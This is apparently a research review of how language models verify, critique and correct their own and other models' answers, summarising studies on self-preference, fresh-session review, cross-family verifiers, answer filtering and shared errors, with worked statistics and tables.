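Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, used drafts that the models had actually written. The prompts contained instructions that a program can check, such as to write everything in capital letters or to include a certain word. When a draft broke an instruction, the researchers found a small edit that, according to the program, fixed the violation without breaking another instruction. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or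 rejected the edit in the same conversation. A model from another family also accepted or rejected it, but in a new conversation and without being told who had written the draft. Neither model was told that a program had approved the edit.

GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B wrote the 85 drafts. The models rejected 15.3% of the valid edits to their own drafts and 20.4% of those to other models' drafts. The difference of −5.1 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so there is no clear sign that models defend their own drafts. In 38 of the 39 cases where a model rejected an edit to its own draft, it gave a flaw in the edit as the reason, such as spoiling a limerick's rhyme, rather than a preference for the original text.

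The comparison is imperfect because the outside judges differed in strictness. The four models that wrote the drafts rejected between 13.7% and 17.5% of edits to their own drafts, while outside models rejected from 8.8% of edits to GPT-4o mini's drafts to 43.6% of edits to Llama's. Strict outside judges could therefore hide some reluctance among models to accept edits to their own drafts. Guey and Bougault say they can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points.

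Accepting a ready-made edit is also much easier than finding an error. The result suggests that reluctance to admit their own mistakes is not what keeps models from correcting simple violations, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed the violations without the edit.

### Reviewing in a fresh session

If a model is less critical of a text in the session where it wrote it, it should find more errors when it reviews the text in a new session. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.6. The model wrote 30 texts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, it inserted five errors into each, 150 in all. It then reviewed the texts either in the session that had produced them or in a new session that contained only the text.

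Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of reported problems that match an inserted error with the share of inserted errors that the review found. The first version of the paper gave the fresh session 28.6% and the original session about 24.5%, and reported a significant advantage. That result no longer holds. While reusing the data, Song found that he could not verify one of the three runs in the original session, because 92% of its error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. The corrected scores below exclude that run.

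| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| Fresh session, text only | 28.6% |
| Original session | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 21.7% |

The 1.5-point difference between the first two rows is not significant (p = 0.26). The scores also varied widely between runs. The fresh session scored 37.2% in the first run but 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two, and it was the best condition only in the first.

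The fresh session did significantly better than a second review in the original session (p = 0.004). That second review mostly made the reports less precise. Of the problems it reported, 21.0% matched an inserted error, compared with 26.2% for a single review in the same session. This is some reason to start a new session for another review, but language confounds even this comparison. The fresh reviews were largely in English and the others in Korean, and the program that matched them to the inserted errors looked for Korean keywords.

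### A different model as reviewer

Song's follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), gave the same 30 texts to reviewers from other developers. Given only the text, GPT-5.4 scored 32.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29.0% and the smaller and cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash 27.0%. None of these scores differs significantly from Claude's 28.6% in a fresh session.

The reviewers did find partly different errors. Song measured the overlap between two reviews as the percentage of errors found by both, out of all those found by at least one. The overlap was 52.2% between two fresh Claude reviews and 59.9% between a fresh one and one from the original session. A fresh Claude review had an overlap of 46.1% with one by GPT-5.4 and 36.5% with one by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The errors found thus varied visibly with the model, but not with the session Claude used.

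This matters when a text can be reviewed twice. In the first run, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, compared with 64 for two fresh reviews by Claude. But on the 29 texts where the mixed pair could be compared with two reviews by GPT-5.4, it was not significantly better, finding 82 of 145 errors while the GPT-5.4 pair found 76. Most of the gain over two Claude reviews may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer of these texts, rather than from its being a different model from the one that wrote them.

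## Fifteen models judging one another's answers

Song's reviewers all read texts by a single model, so the results can't show whether a reviewer does better on a weaker model's work. Zhou and colleagues had fifteen models answer the same problems and judge one another's answers. They found that error detection depends heavily on which model made the error. In mathematics, one verifier rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

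### The grid of 2023

Luo, Lin and colleagues had already built such a grid from different sizes of Google's PaLM 2 in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023). The models answered questions from GSM8K, the programming test HumanEval, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Each size then judged the answers of every size. The judging models wrote an analysis before giving a verdict, but the researchers scored only the verdict, so these "critics" are what this report calls verifiers.

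The researchers chose convincing wrong answers. For GSM8K and TruthfulQA, they used the wrong answer that a generator gave most often, and for code, a faulty program that passed most of its tests. Medium-sized and smaller models, including the Llama models they tested, did little better than guessing. The largest PaLM 2 did clearly better on GSM8K and TruthfulQA but judged only 54.1% of the programs correctly, where guessing would get 50%.

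Larger models were generally good at judging smaller models' answers. Luo and colleagues attributed this to smaller models making more obvious errors. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *CriticBench*, found the same pattern with models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Vicuna families and suggested the same reason.

The questions could also explain the pattern in the 2023 grid. A generator could supply both a right and a wrong answer only for questions it sometimes solved and sometimes failed. For a small model, these tend to be easier questions, which a large verifier can solve. The accuracy figures don't show whether a verifier failed by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting right ones.

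### How the answers were sampled

Zhou and colleagues dealt with both problems. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. The questions came from twelve benchmarks and included 2,347 math problems, 1,196 college-level exam questions, and 901 questions that test reasoning in ordinary language.

A model's ability is its share of right answers over 64 attempts per problem. The researchers measure a problem's difficulty by the average share of right answers to it across all the models, so the models solve a problem at 20% in a fifth of their attempts. This measure depends on which models are tested, but the results on difficulty were similar when the researchers instead used how much eight answers by Qwen2.5-3B differed from one another.

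From each set of 64 answers, the researchers drew eight, four right and four wrong where possible. Every verifier judged each answer separately, without seeing the reference answer, and wrote an explanation before its verdict. Two rates describe the result:

- the acceptance rate, which is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts (the paper's "true positive rate")
- the rejection rate, which is the share of wrong answers that it rejects (the "true negative rate")

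The false acceptance rate is one minus the rejection rate. Balanced accuracy is the average of the acceptance and rejection rates. It is 50% for a verifier that guesses and for one that accepts everything.

To compare the generators on the same problems, the researchers measured rejection only on problems that every generator had answered wrong at least once. For each problem, they picked one wrong answer per generator at random, and they averaged the results over eight such draws. They measured the acceptance rate the same way, using right answers.

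### Right answers to hard problems

In all three domains and across the model families, verifiers accepted more right answers on easier problems. The rejection rate showed no clear trend with difficulty.

This is likely because verifiers often solve the problem again themselves and may get it wrong. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random one back. The question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. Qwen2.5-3B correctly answered 1/3, but GPT-4o, as the verifier, wrongly worked out the answer as 1/5 and rejected Qwen's.

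A simple model shows why this would affect the two rates so differently. Suppose a verifier always solves the problem again, gets it right with probability *q*, and accepts only answers that match its own. Let *m* be the probability that its answer matches the generator's when both are wrong. Then

acceptance rate = *q*

rejection rate = 1 − (1 − *q*)*m*

If *m* is 10% and the verifier's chance of solving the problem falls from 90% to 30%, the rate at which it accepts correct answers also falls from 90% to 30%. The rate at which it rejects wrong answers falls only from 99% to 93%, because its own wrong answer usually differs from the one it is checking. This verifier can therefore reject a wrong answer without identifying the error.

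Zhou and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why verifiers scored below 50% on some hard questions in the ordinary-language domain. If a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one, it never accepts the right answer. It rejects about half of the wrong answers, because it sometimes picks the other wrong option. Its balanced accuracy is then 25%, compared with 50% for random guessing. In mathematics, where there are many possible wrong answers, this effect largely disappears.

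### Wrong answers from strong generators

As generators became stronger, nearly every verifier rejected far fewer of their wrong answers in all three domains. The acceptance rate was mostly above 70% and rose only slightly with the generator's strength.

The 68% and 17% above are for Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics. It rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama 3.1 8B, the weaker generator, and 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, the stronger one. Its false acceptance rates were therefore 32% and 83%.

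The trend also appeared when Qwen2.5-72B received two quite different instructions, one of which told it to solve the problem first, and when the researchers repeated the experiment in mathematics with Qwen3-235B. With their reasoning mode on, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B rejected more wrong answers on easier problems, which the non-reasoning models did not consistently do. But the reasoning models also rejected fewer wrong answers from stronger generators.

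Zhou and colleagues attribute the trend to the kinds of mistakes models make. A weak generator's solution often contradicts itself or contains an obvious slip. A strong generator may make one mistake early and then reason consistently from it, so the solution looks sound.

One example is a problem in which Paul and Jesse each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The correct answer is 13/18. Llama 3.1 8B correctly wrote that the sum is odd if only one of them picks 2, but then counted that case as even and answered 1. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, calculated 13/18 and rejected the answer.

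GPT-4o left out the case where both pick 2, which also makes the sum even, and reached 25/36 without contradicting itself. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this answer and repeated the claim that both numbers must be odd. It had solved the same problem when judging Llama's answer, so it was able to, but here it followed GPT-4o's argument instead of working out its own. A verifier that always solves the problem again would not do this.

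To check their explanation on a larger scale, the researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to search 98,782 wrong answers for surface errors, namely contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing final answers. They then compared how often these errors appeared in each generator's wrong answers to the same problems. They present the analysis as support for their explanation.

The check has a weakness, because GPT-4.1-mini may overlook mistakes in polished solutions just as the verifiers do. It would then find fewer surface errors in strong models' answers than in weak models' answers, even if the errors were equally common in both. A more direct test would be to remove the surface errors from a weak model's solutions, keep the wrong final answers, and see whether verifiers accept the solutions more often.

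There may be causes other than surface errors. Strong generators may make the same mistakes as a strong verifier, which would raise *m* in the model above. Verifiers may also be more likely to accept answers from models in their own family, which a later section covers.

Some of the 83% may be correct acceptances. The comparison includes only problems on which every generator failed at least once in 64 attempts, and a problem with a wrong reference answer is more likely to pass that filter. On such a problem, an answer from Qwen3-32B that was marked wrong may be right, and the verifier would be correct to accept it. The researchers used several extra checks to recognise right answers in unusual formats, but these can't detect a wrong reference answer. It is unclear how many problems had one.

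### How much the verifier's own ability helps

On average across all problems, models that solved more problems were also better verifiers. This relation was nearly linear, but it differed at each level of difficulty.

On medium problems, which the models solved 40% to 50% of the time, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's ability, and the correlation was above 0.9 in every domain. The rise was modest. In mathematics, Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of these problems and had a balanced accuracy of about 75%, compared with about 70% for a model that solved about half of them.

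On hard mathematics problems, which models solved 10% to 30% of the time, verifiers' balanced accuracy rose slightly until their own solve rate reached 10% to 20%, then levelled off at about 65%. In the other two domains, it hardly rose. Qwen3-32B solved more of one set of hard problems than Qwen2.5-72B did, but was no more accurate at verifying answers to them, at about 70%.

Zhou and colleagues call this pattern "threshold-limited". They think a verifier needs a certain level of ability to judge hard problems reliably, and that none of their models had reached it. That is plausible, but the data show only the plateau, not whether accuracy would rise again with a stronger verifier or how strong that verifier would need to be.

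On the easiest problems, solving ability no longer predicts how well a model verifies answers. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved almost all the mathematics problems in the easiest group, yet their balanced accuracy as verifiers differed by about ten points. If both had solved each problem again and compared the answers, both would have scored close to 100%, so at least one of them must often have failed to use its solving ability when verifying. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* similarly reports that, across several benchmarks and model families, models were often less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the same tasks.

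Anyone choosing a verifier for easy problems therefore has to test it on wrong answers, preferably from the generator it will check, and not only on how well it solves the problems itself.

### Choosing among 64 answers

A verifier can improve results by filtering a generator's answers, without revising any of them. Zhou and colleagues had the verifier judge all 64 answers to a problem and discarded those it rejected. The score is the share of correct answers among the remaining answers, or among all 64 if the verifier rejected every one.

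For a single problem, filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is right by

acceptance rate / false acceptance rate

Suppose that Qwen2.5-72B accepts 95% of right answers, and that 60% of each model's answers are right before filtering. Qwen2.5-72B accepts 32% of Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers, so keeping only the answers it accepts would raise the share of right answers to 82%. It accepts 83% of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers, so the share for that model would rise only to 63%.

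Weaker generators should therefore gain more from the same verifier, and they did. On 181 mathematics problems that the models solved 70% to 80% of the time, filtering with GPT-4o as the verifier shrank the gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B from 10.3 to 2.5 percentage points, or by about 76%. Across whole domains, filtering closed more than 30% of the gap for most pairs of weaker and stronger generators. However, the weakest generators did not gain the most, because GPT-4o also rejected more of their right answers.

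Part of the shrinking would occur even if both generators' errors were equally easy to detect. Suppose two generators start at 70% and 80%, and the verifier accepts right answers four times as often as wrong ones for both. Their scores rise to 90.3% and 94.1%, so the gap shrinks by 62%. The result for the Gemma models is useful to someone choosing a generator, but it is weaker evidence than the rejection rates about how easy errors are to detect.

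The same 181 problems also provide a fresh-solution control, because GPT-4o answered them itself.

| Method | Right answers | GPT-4o's output per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B alone | 93.8% | – |
| GPT-4o alone | 95.2% | 482 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B, filtered by GPT-4o | 95.4% | 193 tokens |

Filtering gave no real gain in accuracy over asking GPT-4o directly, but GPT-4o wrote 60% less. The overall saving is smaller, because Qwen3-4B first has to write each solution, at an average of 551 tokens (short pieces of text), and GPT-4o has to read it. Filtering may still be worthwhile for someone who runs a small model cheaply and pays for a large one.

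The researchers also compared a small verifier, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o as the large one. Both filtered answers from a weak generator, Llama 3.2 3B, and a strong one, Qwen2.5-72B. GPT-4o gave clearly larger gains on the weak generator's answers, especially on problems of medium difficulty. On the strong generator's answers, the two verifiers gave similar gains in mathematics, never much more than ten points, because both accepted many wrong answers.

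GPT-4o's advantage also nearly disappeared on the easiest and hardest problems. Both verifiers reliably recognised right answers to the easiest problems, and there were few wrong answers to remove. Neither verified well on the hardest problems. In the ordinary-language domain, the small verifier rejected more of Qwen2.5-72B's wrong answers than GPT-4o did, though both rejected fewer than half. GPT-4o still had slightly higher balanced accuracy because it accepted more right answers.

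In most of these cases, filtering helped little with either verifier. A small verifier can therefore replace a large one mainly where using no verifier would work almost as well.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that larger verifiers alone won't overcome these limits, but a comparison of two verifiers isn't enough to establish that. Qwen2.5-7B is small but good at mathematics for its size, and newer models are far stronger than GPT-4o. The larger verifier added little in these cases, but a much stronger one might still help.

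Most of these scores are for an answer picked at random from those the verifier accepted. People can instead take a majority vote, which already removes many errors that don't recur across answers. Luo and colleagues tested how much filtering adds to a majority vote over 64 answers per GSM8K question, with each model checking its own answers when the vote was close. Accuracy rose from 91.3% to 92.7% for PaLM 2, from 83.5% to 84.0% for ChatGPT and from 95.8% to 96.2% for GPT-4. These gains are much smaller than those over a random pick, though the scores had little room to rise.

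### Verdicts are not repairs

A verifier can only choose among the answers it receives. If all 64 are wrong, even a perfect verifier can't produce a right answer. Like other tests of pure verifiers, the grids don't measure a correction rate.

Lin and colleagues tested how well models judge answers and how well they correct them. (Their benchmark, CriticBench, is different from the 2023 benchmark of the same name.) They collected about 3,800 answers by eight models to questions in mathematics, common sense, programming and other areas. Seventeen models judged each answer, and 15 of them also wrote a corrected version based on their own critique. In a further test, these 15 revised only the answers known to be wrong, so the correction rate can be calculated directly from the change in accuracy.

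At the start, 48.4% of the answers were right. The table shows results with worked examples in the prompt. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Solving the questions itself | Verdicts (F1) | Accuracy after correction | Correction rate on known errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 31.7 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 39.4 | 32.5 | 45.8 | 5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.5 | 52.5 | 46.9 | 14 |
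| GPT-3.5 | 62.7 | 59.9 | 51.2 | 25 |
| GPT-4 | 74.3 | 86.0 | 70.0 | 51 |

The F1 score is calculated as in Song's experiments, with rejected answers in place of reported problems, and it favors verifiers that reject many answers. Rejecting every answer would score 68.1%, compared with 50.8% for random guessing, the baseline Lin and colleagues use. With worked examples in the prompt, only GPT-4 scored above 68.1%, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the other models told right answers from wrong ones.

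GPT-4 was a good verifier, but it corrected only about half of the answers known to be wrong. The three Llama models lowered accuracy. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model corrected only 14% of known errors, though this was much higher than the rate for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

The three strongest models in the table scored lower when correcting other models' answers than when solving the questions themselves. GPT-4 got 74.3% right when solving and 70.0% when correcting. The drop was 8.6 points for Llama 2 70B and 11.5 points for GPT-3.5. The smaller Llama models scored higher when correcting, but only because they left many of the better models' right answers unchanged.

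## Models judging their own answers, their family's and other families'

In the fifteen-model grid, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from strong generators than from weak ones. The grid did not show whether a verifier is also more lenient towards its own answers or those of its family. Lu, Teehan and colleagues tested this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) and found that models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model of another family check them. Later experiments confirm that models accept too many of their own errors, but suggest that using a verifier from another family reduces the problem only slightly.

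### Verifier gain

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks, which ranged from Sudoku and competition mathematics to multiple-choice science questions. Each verifier read a question and an answer, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers compared how models judged their own answers (self-verification), those of other models in their family (intra-family verification) and those of models in other families (cross-family verification).

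To measure how much a verifier helps, they defined verifier gain:

verifier gain = precision − generator's accuracy

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. If *p* is the generator's accuracy, *a* the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and *f* its false acceptance rate, then

precision = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose a generator gets 60 out of 100 questions right, and the verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The verifier accepts 54 right answers and 16 wrong ones, so its precision is 54/70, or 77.1%, a gain of 17.1 points over the generator's 60% accuracy. The table compares this with two other cases.

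| Generator's accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts | Precision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 40% | 78% | 77.1% | +17.1 |
| 60% | 90% | 80% | 62% | 62.8% | +2.8 |
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90.0% | 0 |

The verifier in the last row accepts every answer, so it catches no errors. Its verdicts are still correct 90% of the time because 90% of the generator's answers are correct. A strong model that checks its own answers can look like a good verifier for the same reason.

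Verifier gain estimates the benefit of rejection sampling, in which the generator keeps writing new answers until the verifier accepts one. Lu and colleagues ran this procedure on 144 pairs of models with up to ten attempts per question. The predicted and measured gains agreed more closely as the number of attempts rose.

The formula can still overestimate the gain, because it pools easy and hard questions. On a hard question, the generator may write wrong answers until the verifier accepts one by mistake. Suppose a generator solves half of the questions 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The formula gives a gain of 25 points, but rejection sampling would answer 96% of the easy questions and 25% of the hard ones correctly, a gain of only 11 points. Verifier gain is therefore better for ranking pairs of models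 than for predicting how much accuracy will rise.

### Larger verifiers

The main results cover 21 models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, all trained further after learning to predict text. Larger verifiers gave more correct verdicts and rejected fewer right answers. How often they accepted wrong answers varied less consistently with size, and often rose with size within a family, for example when DeepSeek models judged one another. Models that solved more questions accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their family, but slightly fewer from other families.

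For Qwen3 and DeepSeek, having a model check its own answers brought almost no gain, having another model from the same family check them brought a little more, and having a model from a different family check them brought the most. The older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models gained more from checking their own answers.

The rise in false acceptance rate under self-verification doesn't prove that larger models are more lenient, because changing the verifier also changes the generator. A larger model's remaining errors tend to be on harder questions, and the fifteen-model grid suggests that such errors are harder for any verifier to detect. But this can't explain the rise among the DeepSeek models in the intra-family comparison, where the largest model judges only smaller ones and so should have had a lower false acceptance rate.

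In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), smaller open models accepted flawed proofs substantially more often than frontier models, so greater size alone does not seem to make verifiers lenient.

Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 and DeepSeek gain little from self-verification because they already check their work while solving a problem. A model that has already caught the errors it can recognise will find few more in a further check. The researchers searched models' outputs for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong", and found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

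The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The four families differ in many other ways, and a model can write "wait" without checking anything. A better test would be to stop a model from checking its first answer and measure whether a separate check then becomes more useful.

Further training changed the results even when model size stayed the same. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with this training solved more questions than their base versions, but they accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-verification. Both families also became more useful for verifying other families' answers, especially Qwen3.

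The researchers also propose that verifiers favour solutions that resemble their own. They used a separate program to measure how similar twelve models' solutions were. The more alike the generator's and verifier's solutions were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted, within and across families. However, two strong models may write similar solutions because both often reach the right answer, so the measure may partly reflect ability.

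The "DeepSeek" models in this experiment are also counted as a different family from Qwen, although they are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. If related models share errors, this labeling makes the advantage of an unrelated verifier look smaller than it is.

### Six models and one another's medical errors

A fairer test of leniency has every verifier judge the same wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the study of questions about medical images, did this with six small open models and five sets of questions.

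When the models judged their own answers, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones. The averages for the five question sets imply that they also accepted about 84% of the right ones, so a verdict of "correct" was little evidence that an answer was right. The 71.0% may not apply to other subjects, since in a smaller comparison of five models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on general ones.

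The researchers then collected 20,394 wrong answers from the six models and had all six judge each one, which produced 122,364 judgments. Because all the answers were wrong, every acceptance was a false acceptance. Each verifier worked in a new session and was not told which model had written the answer.

A statistical model then separately estimated how readily each verifier accepts wrong answers in general, how readily verifiers overall accept each generator's errors, and how much the odds of acceptance rise when the verifier and generator are the same model. The last estimate is the adjusted odds ratio. A value of 1 would mean that, after accounting for the other two factors, a verifier is as likely to accept its own errors as another model's.

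Odds are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection. If a verifier accepts 60% of comparable errors by other models, the odds are 1.5. The lowest odds ratio in the study, 2.32, would raise the odds to 3.48, or 78% acceptance. The highest, 8.53, would raise acceptance to 93%.

| Verifier | Odds ratio for own errors | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers (points) | Extra acceptance of own right answers (points) |
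|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |

All six odds ratios are well above 1 and very unlikely to be due to chance, which is strong evidence that these models accept their own errors more readily than other models' errors.

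The two columns on the right come from a further test with 600 correct and 600 wrong answers, and show how much more often each verifier accepted its own answers than those of other models. The difference averaged 17.6 points for wrong answers and 10.5 points for correct ones, so the verifiers' general preference for their own answers could account for much of the effect.

The remaining difference of 7.1 points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0) depends heavily on Gemma; the other five models average 3.3 points. When the researchers compared odds instead of percentages and corrected for the six comparisons, no single model had a significantly stronger preference for its own wrong answers than for its own right ones. MedGemma had the highest odds ratio for its own errors but favoured its right and wrong answers about equally.

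Jin and colleagues mention shared blind spots and answer style only as possible causes. The verifiers were not told which model had written the answers, so an explicit label can't be the cause here, though it could be in the experiments with relabelled injected errors.

Another of their experiments supports the blind-spot explanation. The models retried questions they had answered wrongly, without seeing their earlier answers. Of 1,503 attempts, 8.3% were right, and 75.7% repeated the original error or gave a compatible one. A model that checks an answer by solving the problem again will therefore accept most of its own errors, even if it has no preference for its own text.

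The researchers also used such fresh attempts to verify answers, accepting the original answer if the new one agreed. This method accepted about 90% of wrong answers, compared with 73% for ordinary verification on the same question sets. The chance that the verifier's wrong answer matches the generator's, *m* in the previous section's simple model of re-solving, is evidently high when both answers come from the same model.

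Accepting wrong answers as right also kept the models from correcting them. The models revised their answers over five rounds, using their own verdicts and explanations as feedback. Depending on the question set, only 1.5% to 5.9% of initially wrong answers ended up right. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, so the models must also have changed roughly a tenth of their right answers to wrong ones.

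The researchers designed a procedure called MirageCheck to make the model accept fewer wrong answers. When the model accepts an answer, it solves the problem again without seeing that answer. If the two answers disagree, it turns the disagreement into a narrow question about the image, such as which side an abnormality is on, and looks at the image again with both answers hidden. It keeps its original verdict only if this observation supports it.

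The share of wrong answers accepted fell from 73% to 40%, but the published averages imply that the share of right answers accepted also fell, from about 84% to 62%. In the five-round experiment, the procedure kept accuracy steady at about 41% instead of letting it fall.

### Leniency or harder errors?

A reasoning model showed a similar gap between judging its own errors and judging another model's. For *RiddleBench*, Halder, Saji and colleagues (2025) collected puzzles, such as working out who sits next to whom, from practice papers for Indian government exams. They gave QwQ-32B flawed reasoning, either its own or DeepSeek-R1's, and asked it whether the reasoning was sound.

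| Author of the reasoning | Flagged as flawed | Accepted as sound | Reached the length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B itself | 133 of 768 (17.3%) | 520 (67.7%) | 115 (14.9%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 286 of 648 (44.1%) | 293 (45.2%) | 69 (10.6%) |

The two models solved almost the same share of all the puzzles, 50.9% and 50.6%, so a difference in overall strength doesn't explain the gap. But the errors came from different puzzles. QwQ failed on every puzzle in the first row, while DeepSeek-R1's failures probably include some that QwQ can solve. A fair comparison would use only puzzles that both models got wrong.

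The model had only flawed work to judge, as in Li's verdict test, so a coin toss isn't a valid baseline for the 44.1%, though Halder and colleagues describe that figure as no better than one.

QwQ also got another chance to judge some of the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning it had accepted. It changed its verdict in 12 of 273 cases, kept it in 121, and reached the length limit in the other 140. Asking the same verifier again therefore works poorly here, even when another model made the error.

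In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own proofs than in the other models' proofs. This was probably because its errors were hard to spot rather than because it was lenient towards its own work, since GPT-5 also caught the smallest share in Gemini's proofs. GPT-5, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4 all found Claude's errors the easiest to spot, and Claude was the weakest of the three.

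Studies of self-preference, which ask an evaluator to choose between its own answer and another model's, face the same difficulty. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) describes a control that replaces the evaluator's own answers with those of models of similar ability. On MATH500, this removed 98.8% of the apparent self-preference, so ability explains nearly all of it there. Ability explains less of the effect on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, where seven of the eleven evaluators still significantly preferred their own answers.

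*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) suggests that capable models often prefer their own answers because those answers are better. When the evaluator's answer was wrong and the alternative was right, stronger models chose their own answer more often than weaker ones did, but their errors were probably also harder to detect. Longer reasoning before the verdict made the evaluators more accurate, so they were capable of detecting at least some of the errors.

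A model can also accept an error from another source if it looks plausible. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model received wrong answers that it had not written. It changed 75% of the plausible ones, 93% of those that were on topic but clearly wrong, and 99% of those that belonged to a different question. A model's own wrong answers are likely to seem plausible to it, so it would often accept them even if it didn't favor its own work.

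### When a model agrees with itself

If a model's verdict on its own answer tends to repeat the judgment behind that answer, agreement between the two is weak evidence that the answer is right. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured this agreement in ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked each model to write something with a certain property and then asked it whether what it wrote had that property.

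In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer. It then answers its own version and counts as consistent if it picks that option. In other tests, it writes an example of a concept, or a deliberately flawed explanation, and then judges what it wrote. On the rescaled scores, 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The ten models averaged 0.40 on the "none of the above" test and 0.89 when judging whether their own examples of a concept were valid.

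For each model and medical concept, the researchers then compared consistency with how often the model repeated mistakes that doctors had confirmed. More consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for scores on a medical exam. The fitted coefficient of 1.116 means a model scoring 0.2 higher on consistency had about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

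This relation held across models, but a given model's consistency on a concept did not predict whether it would make mistakes about that concept. The result therefore depends on a comparison of only ten models (p = 0.036), and the differences among them could have other causes.

The relation also became much weaker without one test, in which models write a deliberately incomplete explanation and then judge it. Such explanations resemble a common medical mistake in the data, advice that is broadly right but leaves out a warning. A model that accepts incomplete explanations may well give incomplete advice.

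Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they can't fully separate consistency from a tendency to answer yes, and they did not measure false acceptance directly. Their results are a reason not to treat a model's agreement with itself as a sign of reliability, even in newer models, but they don't show that consistency causes mistakes.

### How much another family helps

Lu and colleagues recommend a verifier that "thinks differently" from the generator, which in their results usually meant one from another family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that using a verifier from another family brings little benefit. They asked 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, to judge true and false claims from five datasets. They measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both models in a pair accept.

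If the two models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then

false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap expected from independent errors, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. In the main comparison, the average correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' judgments, the correlation again fell, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

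An example shows why the benefit is so small. If both models accept 20% of false claims, the first term is 4% whatever their families, so lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 only reduces false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the model from the other family is less accurate and accepts 26% of false claims, false agreement rises back to 9.8%. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs in the study, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

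The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measured different things. Lu and colleagues measured how often a verifier accepts a generator's wrong answers. The closest equivalent in the example is the share of one model's errors that the other repeats, which is 49% within a family and 41% across families. A verifier from another family accepts fewer errors, as Lu and colleagues found, but it still accepts many.

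Gorbett and colleagues also used claims from fixed datasets, so no model judged its own answers. They note that errors may be more strongly correlated when one model judges another's output. They used simple classifiers to read the judgments from the models' internal activity and did not let the models reason first. Their result weakens the case for choosing a verifier by family, but it isn't evidence that self-verification is any safer.

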